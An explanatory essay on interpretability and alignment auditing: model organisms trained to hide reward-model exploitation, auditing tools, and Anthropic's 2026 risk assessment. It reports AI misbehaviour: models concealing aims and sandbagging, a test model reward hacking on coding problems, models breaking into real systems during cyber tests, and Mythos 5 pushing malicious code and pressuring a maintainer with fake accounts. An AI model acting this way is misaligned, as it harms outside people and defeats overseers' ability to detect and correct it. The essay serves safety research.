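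Both accounts could be partly right. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 might be responding to positions on a circle where numbers repeat every ten steps. But the difference matters for predicting errors. If a model applies one general procedure, an explanation of that procedure covers untested sums. Hundreds of separate rules may not cover every sum, and researchers would have to understand how all the rules combine to find the gaps.

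### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's study of line breaks is one of the most complete explanations of a natural ability in a commercial model. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line will end, although it sees only tokens and never the width of the letters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out most of the procedure that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses:

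1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break, from the number of tokens and their lengths.
2. Other heads compare this count with the line width. They rotate one representation so that it matches the other when only a few characters remain, and several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.
3. Late in the network, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it plans to write, and predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

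In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku starts a new line.

The count lies on a curve that twists through six dimensions, which lets the model keep 150 values distinct without making any of them very large. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations in these six dimensions with the average for a different count, Haiku broke the line in a different place. Removing that part harmed line-break predictions much more than other predictions. The researchers also used their explanation to build "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the attention heads and make Haiku misjudge its position.

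The explanation is still incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines to estimate the line width. It might use the longest line so far or an average of recent ones, which would give different predictions on irregular text. A simple rule based on the representations in step 3 identified the correct line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91, well short of the precision a proof would need. The researchers also warn that the method takes a lot of their time and suits quantities they already know how to measure, such as length.

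A follow-up study by the company T-Tech, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also found features in open models that track position in a line. Automatic labels often missed these features' role in counting, so a catalogue of labelled features would not have revealed the algorithm. In a small transformer trained only on line breaks, *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* found that accurate predictions began when the curve for counting formed. Removing the curve's dimensions had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve took shape.

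### What an absence claim would require

Testing a network on all 12,769 questions is enough to show that it never makes a mistake in adding modulo 113. But nobody can test a language model on every input, and probes, features and circuits each cover only part of the model. An algorithm-level explanation of the whole network, with a limit on the effect of everything it leaves out, would apply even to inputs nobody has thought of. Of the five levels, only this one could therefore support a broad absence claim about a language model.

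Suppose that, according to such an explanation, refusal scores at least 5 points higher than compliance on every request for help with a bioweapon. If we could prove that the unexplained parts of the model change this lead by at most 2 points, refusal would always score higher. But if the best limit we could prove were 6 points, the explanation would not guarantee refusal, even if the real effect never exceeded 0.1.

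No frontier model has an explanation like this. The errors that ruined some of Gross and colleagues' proofs arose in a network with one layer and no MLP, whereas a frontier model has many more layers and performs a vast number of tasks. A proof also needs an exact definition of the property being proved. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has an exact definition of deception or of a request for help with a bioweapon.

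Even much smaller networks can be hard to explain fully. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC judges how well researchers understand a network by whether they can estimate its accuracy from its weights, without running examples. For a network with 10 parameters, they correctly deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. In a network with 432 parameters, they found neurons that track the largest number so far, but most of the other neurons were too densely connected to explain.

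The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 parameters, so size alone does not determine how hard a network is to explain. Its task is unusually regular, and mathematicians had already worked out the trigonometry that describes it. ARC also applies a stricter standard than Nanda and colleagues did, counting an explanation as complete only if it accounts for the network's accuracy, including its errors.

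ARC is now looking for algorithms that produce such estimates automatically, since explaining each network by hand would not scale. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the plan to use these explanations against misalignment "an ambitious bet". In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) set a more modest target of estimating a small network's loss from its weights at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation. Even this can be surprisingly hard. These estimates would describe how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst, which avoids the problem that weakened the compact proofs. But an estimate can only suggest that a failure is extremely unlikely, not prove that it will never happen.

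## Experiments that compare the levels directly

Nobody has an algorithm-level explanation of a whole language model, so auditors have to choose among partial methods. To find out which methods help, researchers deliberately plant a flaw in a model, known as a model organism, then give auditors different tools and count how often the auditors find the flaw.

### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They used their model organism that secretly exploited supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score responses during training.

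*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which the researchers repeated with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The model first learned from synthetic documents about 52 invented reward-model biases, such as a liking for film recommendations or needless decimal places. It then practised exploiting all but five of them, and finally learned not to reveal its aim when questioned. The model also exploited the five biases it had not practised, so it seems to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

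Four teams investigated the original model organism without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found its hidden aim, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, without access to its weights or training data, and did not find the aim.

The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success is not clear evidence for white-box methods. Someone who finds thousands of documents about reward-model biases in the training data has nearly found the answer without looking inside the model. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the data.

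Human teams also cannot play again once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent solved it 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

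Prompting revealed the biases less often in the open replication than in the original model organism. One black-box technique makes a model write the user's next message instead of its own, in the hope that it will reveal more that way. Another makes it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. On the original organism, the first technique revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. On the replication, they almost never did once the model had been trained to hide its aim.

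A sparse autoencoder found one feature that was active when the replicated model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding a decimal place. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team to the answer. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to technical text, including chemistry.

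### The 56 models in AuditBench

A single model organism is a narrow basis for comparing methods, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. All play PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

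The researchers used two methods to train each behaviour into the model. One used 3,000 chats that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. The other used 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed to their behaviour. In figures that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026, models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on chats on about 9%. The researchers then trained every model against confession, using two methods. The milder one trains the model on answers from which another model has removed the confession. The stronger one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also trains the model away from the original confessing answers. In the March figures, KTO reduced confession to about 2% for the models trained on documents and about 1% for those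 trained on chats. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession give 56 combinations.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could chat with the target in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

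### Success rates by tool

| Tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

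In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text without the formatting that marks a chat. In the scaffolded version, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all on the target and returns the results to the agent. Text completion did no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

The 58.0% average combines very different results for document-trained and chat-trained models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stronger. Its average on the chat-trained models must therefore have been only about 31%. This makes sense because a model that has learned about PRISM-4 from documents will tend to produce similar text when asked to continue a document. The tool partly retrieves the training data, so it would be much less useful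 for finding a flaw that came from somewhere else.

White-box tools also did best on the easiest models. The agent could use one of five such tools: sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations), or one of two kinds of steering. This table shows how their average success rate differed from that of ordinary chat.

| Behaviour learned from | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
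|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Chats | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

The best of the five were activation oracles and steering with a vector taken from prompts that had made models confess. But even on the easiest models, white-box tools did worse than scaffolded black-box tools. On chat-trained models with the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

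Some gains were much larger than average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. One of 16 audits using ordinary chat found this. The number rose to eight with sparse autoencoder features related to AI governance, and to 14 with an activation oracle. But it reached 15 with scaffolded text completion, which doesn't require access to activations.

No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's staff. The tools that read activations had run on 50 general prompts, which may not have activated the relevant concept. However, when the agent made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

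### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the audits. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two-thirds of the audits that offered unscaffolded text completion, a useful tool, the agents never used it. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that scaffolded text completion reliably found in document-trained models.

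Other tools distracted the agents. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Petri's summaries mostly concerned sabotage, because its standard scenarios do, and agents that read them questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. The agents with summaries more often found a tendency to agree with users who are wrong (41 of 64 audits, up from 17), but less often found a model's concern for animal welfare (37 audits, down from 60).

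Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

A more capable auditor might make better use of the same features, and the researchers expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. AuditBench therefore measures how well a tool and an auditor perform together. Its results are good evidence about what helps Claude Haiku 4.5, but weaker evidence about how much information the activations contain.

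### Explaining natural behaviour with CHIVE

Both experiments used flaws that researchers had planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead studied mistakes and oddities that models produce without special training. Nobody knows the true causes in advance, so they judged an explanation by whether it predicted the effects of editing the prompt.

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out surprising behaviour, then edits the prompt in up to about 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

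In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input, then adds the second. For randomNum(10, 2), the first step gives 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9.

The investigator suspected that the names of the inputs caused the mistake. "Max" suggests an upper limit on the result, but the function doesn't use it that way. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original script, but in one of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

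This claim about cause is based entirely on behaviour. It identifies what in the prompt causes the mistake and predicts what will happen with new names, but it doesn't describe the computation that leads from "max" to the wrong range. An investigation costs about $1 to $2.

### Three tools that gave no advantage

Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test interpretability tools. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. They left out edits with effects in between.

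Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others were also allowed up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in sentences) or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives AUROCs for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
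| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for different limits on tool use. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this brought no improvement.

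The tools did influence the answers. In one case, Gemma mistook computer-generated code for a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated this idea throughout the explanation and never mentioned the surrounding code. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without that context.

In another case, a user asked Gemma to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch but did not name a channel. Gemma used "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the conversation, the predictor had identified the default as the source of the name.

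The descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. Of the 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, only three had descriptions from the autoencoder that made the causal link explicit. Reading activations can show that a concept is present, but these questions were about whether it affected the behaviour.

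### Why the test excluded interventions

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors edit prompts, steer the model or patch its activations. The correct answers came from interventions, so a predictor that could intervene could run nearly the same experiment it was supposed to predict. For example, it could suppress Gemma's representation of "max" and check whether the mistake disappeared, and a correct answer would then show only that the experiment worked.

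This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the methods that have produced the strongest causal evidence from inside models. Researchers confirmed that Claude 3.5 Haiku used "Texas" as an intermediate step by replacing it with "California", rather than by reading a list of features. The test also left out attribution graphs. The researchers suggest that answering causal questions may require access to weights or circuits, or that better tools could find the missing links in activations.

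Anyone with access to the model could also have answered these questions by editing the prompt. Interpretability is most useful when no such edit exists, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones, but the two kinds may depend on different information.

The researchers also examined whether these tools are better at suggesting explanations than at testing them, as their defenders often argue. They used four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a model's behaviour. In one, the model answered an English prompt in Russian because faulty training data paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models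 and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The tools may still be useful for suggesting explanations when nobody has noticed any odd behaviour.

### Planted flaws that are too easy to find

Similar tools had helped auditors find planted flaws but did not help with natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how researchers plant flaws. Narrow training can make a model represent its training topic constantly, so an auditor can look for active concepts that are absent from the prompt. Gemma's mistake about randomNum came from words in the prompt, so this kind of search would not have revealed it.

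In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used up to seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

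Even so, white-box tools found quirks much more easily with some training methods than with others, and the ranking of methods changed from one quirk to another. The most realistic method put the quirk into the data for a model's normal training instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. It usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret.

The researchers also made copies by training a clean model from a different family on an organism's responses. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but only 16.3% of the time in the copies. This may be because the originals were trained on text in an unnatural style, which itself affected their activations, while the copies were trained only on another model's normal writing.

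A high detection rate on one set of organisms may therefore mostly reflect how researchers made them. The models tested had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the exact figures may not apply to a large model with a dangerous flaw. The results do show that two models that behave alike can differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret.

### Planted flaws that are too hard to find

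Training can also damage a model in ways that make its flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined two published sets of model organisms. One set had learned hidden rules for decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from training on one-word answers ("yes" or "no"). When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reasons. An auditor who relied on explanations would fail with this model, but only because the training had damaged its ability to give them.

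Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these organisms with a gentler method that compares better and worse answers. The models recovered much of their general ability, and the more a model recovered, the more the logit lens tended to help auditors work out its rule. Among the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had made, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

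The pattern was less consistent in a third set of models, which Wang and colleagues trained to make biased medical decisions. One bias led a model to choose low doses for Asian patients, and another to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that were better at general conversation. All these results are correlations, so some other effect of the training could explain them.

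There are ways to limit the damage. Wang and colleagues averaged an organism's weights with those of the original model:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × organism's weights

Setting *q* to 1 gives the full organism, and setting it to 0 gives the original model. In one model with a bias about patients' age, the bias was about as frequent as before when *q* was 0.8. Lower values restored more of the model's medical accuracy but eventually weakened the bias.

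Mistakes in building model organisms can also affect the results. In AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the examples for the stronger training against confession wrongly taught the model to write a user's message. Some models then continued their answers with invented user replies, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for the hidden flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues found the error by scanning more than 11,000 audit transcripts, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

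### Flaws that do not appear during the audit

In these trials, black-box methods depended on getting the model to show or mention its flaw. With prompting alone, the auditor did better on medical models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a rank correlation of 0.79). Black-box audits would probably do worse on a model that had learned to leave its flaws out of its reasoning, as happened in the Google training run that accidentally penalised mentioning them.

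Rare triggers cause a similar problem. If a behaviour appears on one in 1,000 of the prompts an auditor might try, an agent that sends 50 prompts has about a 5% chance of seeing it. Sending five batches of 100 scaffolded prompts raises the chance to 39%, which helps to explain why scaffolding works. But if the behaviour appears on one prompt in a million, the chance of seeing it with those 500 prompts is only 0.05%. The agent in AuditBench overcame this problem with the model that favoured Anthropic's staff because the model's own output included the trigger, which might not happen with a model whose training left no such trace.

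Models that deliberately underperform, or sandbag, may be even harder to audit. In a separate 2025 auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging models. A low score can look the same whether a model is hiding an ability or lacks it.

Audits also need to be tested on models without a planted flaw. Every model in AuditBench has one, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, and five models are too few to estimate how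 often an audit would miss a saboteur or accuse a harmless model.

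## Evidence from inside models in Anthropic's 2026 risk assessment

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk assessment of its own models. It concluded that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in those models was low. A developer assessing its own new model has no planted flaw to check its conclusion against.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model overall that Anthropic uses only internally. The company had been more confident earlier in the year. In February it rated the risk "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still put the risk from Claude Mythos Preview at very low, but higher than for previous models.

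*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the definition of misalignment behind the rating. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave). A model that schemes within a single run of the network therefore counts as misaligned even if its answer looks harmless. No existing method can check a whole model for such computations, so Anthropic had to argue from less direct evidence.

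### The argument for a low rating

Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. It then divides misalignment into three types. Known misalignment is what Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it occurs across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent if it occurs in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each type,

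risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, but Anthropic expects little harm from it | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Less certain, but Anthropic expects little harm from it | Likely |

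Much of this depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, Anthropic can treat the lack of evidence of serious misalignment as a sign that the models are not seriously misaligned.

If the model could act covertly, several factors in the formula would rise together, because past tests would be less informative and safeguards less effective. In an invented example, if pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and safeguards would fail to prevent 20% of the harm, the product is 0.2% of the potential harm. With covert capabilities, the figures might be 10% and 80%, making the product 8%, or 40 times as much. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes as the first limitation of its assessment.

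### What tests, readouts and capability limits contributed

Much of the evidence about covert capabilities came from behavioural tests. According to thezvi, the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, keeping relevant thoughts out of their chain of thought, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise such tests and fail them on purpose.

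A natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of a model's activations can reveal that the model is aware of a test it has not mentioned. thezvi considers this evidence somewhat reassuring, but the model may be aware of a test even when the descriptions don't mention it.

Anthropic's argument that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely also relies on its experience with earlier models. It trained them in similar ways and found nothing so severe. In separate experiments, it deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, and their bad behaviour was easy to notice. It became less confident in this argument after an incident at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

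The alignment assessment, a large set of tests and audits, is the other main support. Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness partly weakens it. thezvi thinks the effect could be much larger, especially in a dangerous model, which would have the most reason to behave differently in tests. Another worry is that Anthropic knows in advance what it will measure, so its training may improve the scores more than it improves the model. Claude raised the same concern in a review of the assessment that Anthropic included in the report.

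Capability limits matter most for context-dependent misalignment, which tests are likely to miss. A model would have to do many things right to cause a catastrophe through one of the eight routes, and Anthropic argues that its current models cannot. This argument holds even if a model has bad intentions, but it will no longer apply once models are capable enough.

Anthropic also expects that a model attempting serious harm would try more than once, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But if all ten attempts exploit the same weakness, the chance of catching any of them could stay near 20%.

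Recent experience gives some reason for doubt. Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic found out only when it searched old transcripts after the events at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, which turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe. The larger search is much better evidence, but it looked for signs of internet access, which would not reveal a model that was subtly sabotaging research.

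### METR's review

METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, had examined an earlier assessment. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it doubted whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Model 2 had not been released publicly, so there was no such evidence for it.

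Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was again that Anthropic was right. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training.

However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

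These two judgments are compatible because a reviewer can believe that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe without knowing whether it is misaligned. METR's agreement is therefore weak support for the methods Anthropic used to look for misalignment, and it would not apply to a more capable model with the same results.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for a separate assessment of how far the models could automate AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from this source was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed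 Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Although that threshold does not measure the ability to evade oversight, the possibility that models have crossed it suggests that developers cannot rely on capability limits for long.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer

The August assessment did not cover the transcripts from one serious incident, because Anthropic had not yet reviewed them. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately enabled, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

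In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation, in which case the attack was based on a factual mistake. Or it may have adopted that belief because it allowed the attack to go ahead. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by running the model in simulated copies of the test, reading its reasoning and asking it about the scope of the task.

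As in the original incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is hard to explain as a sincere mistake, but it does not prove that the model was deliberately making excuses, because a model might fail to apply what it knows while working on a task. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

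Readouts of activations could narrow this down, as the Jacobian lens did when Claude Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results. An investigator would need to find out what Mythos 5 represented before it wrote that the maintainer was simulated, because afterwards its activations will probably represent simulation whether or not it was sincere. The investigator would then need to change that earlier representation and see whether the attack still happened.

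The same ambiguity affects evidence of improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in these tests. Better training could explain it, or the models could be more aware that they are being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, mentioning a simulation could excuse almost anything a model did in a test.

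### The dispute over what internal evidence can prove

The most ambitious goal for internal evidence comes from Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), which called for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared the ideal tool to a brain scan that could reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. Auditors have since used internal methods to find hidden aims, and Anthropic uses such methods to assess new models. But the July assessment's conclusion still depended on capability limits. Even detecting most problems would not be enough for some decisions, because a clean result would still leave a real chance of an undetected flaw.

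Neel Nanda objects to the word "reliably". He doubts that either internal or behavioural methods can provide high reliability, so he favours combining them.

Combining methods helps less when they fail on the same models. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of dangerous models and internal readouts miss 40%. If the failures are independent, 12% of dangerous models escape both. If the readouts miss every model that the tests miss, 30% escape both. Training a model to hide its aims might defeat both methods, as it defeated many tools in AuditBench. Internal evidence can therefore still be useful under Nanda's argument, but developers would have to measure how often it fails on the same models as other tests.

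In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that internal evidence alone probably won't persuade people to do something costly, such as withdrawing a profitable model. A company's leaders could see for themselves that a model had sabotaged a project, but if a probe fired on the word "sabotage", they would have to trust the researchers' account of what the probe measures. Sceptics could also offer many harmless explanations for why it fired.

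The history of deception probes supports Greenblatt, since several turned out to track obedience or the wording of a prompt rather than deception. But internal evidence can lead investigators to behaviour they would otherwise have missed. If a readout suggests that a model favours certain users, an auditor can compare its answers to different users and show the difference to anyone. Greenblatt's argument is consistent with this, but it is harder to apply when the behaviour appears only after steering, because a sceptic can say that the steering caused it.

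The attack on the software maintainer also shows that observing behaviour does not always reveal its cause. Everyone could see what Mythos 5 had done, but people could still disagree about whether it was a sincere mistake or an excuse, and the answer affects how Anthropic should fix it. Internal evidence may be most persuasive in cases like this, where only the cause of the behaviour is in dispute.

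In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more broadly against trying to reverse-engineer networks. They say large models are complex systems, like weather or brains, whose behaviour may not reduce to a few mechanisms that a person could understand. They add that years of work had produced little of practical use. They prefer to start with a model's overall behaviour and its broad representations, and study smaller parts only where that helps.

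Their argument is strongest against complete reverse-engineering, since even networks with a few hundred parameters are difficult to explain fully. It is much weaker against studying the mechanism behind one important behaviour, because a safety question rarely needs an explanation of the whole model. For example, an attribution graph showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku made up the value of a cosine, although most of the model remained unexplained. Their alternative also has problems, because probes and steering vectors for broad concepts such as honesty can track the wrong thing.

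Friedman and Duede hold that claims about a model's internals also need behavioural testing. A researcher may label a feature "deception" after reading the texts that activate it, but the label implies something about what the model will do, which only the model's behaviour can confirm. The two "green" features in Claude are a simple example, since researchers could tell them apart only by suppressing them.

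This requirement seems right for claims about causes, but it has the same problem as deception probes. If a model deceives people only when it is confident that nobody is checking, researchers can confirm a deception feature on lies they can verify, but not on the cases that matter most.

### From reverse-engineering to present uses

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its change in December 2025. Progress towards complete explanations had been slower than the team hoped, and several of its own results had been disappointing, including evidence that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes. Models had also become capable enough to show behaviour that safety researchers wanted to explain, so the team no longer had to study toy problems and hope the lessons would carry over.

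The team now chooses a safety problem first and measures progress on a proxy task, a test with a clear result that stands in for the larger goal. For evaluation awareness, one such task would be to make a model behave as it would outside a test. The researchers try simple methods, such as prompting or a linear probe, before more complicated ones. They still allow open-ended exploration, but with a time limit and a practical test at the end. Under the old approach, a method could score well for reconstructing activations accurately without helping anyone understand or control a model.

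Anthropic made a similar move in December 2026, from full reverse-engineering towards present safety uses. The drawback is that neither team now mainly aims for the complete explanation needed to support a broad claim that something is absent from a model. But no such explanation was close for any large model, and developers have to decide every few months whether to release a new one.

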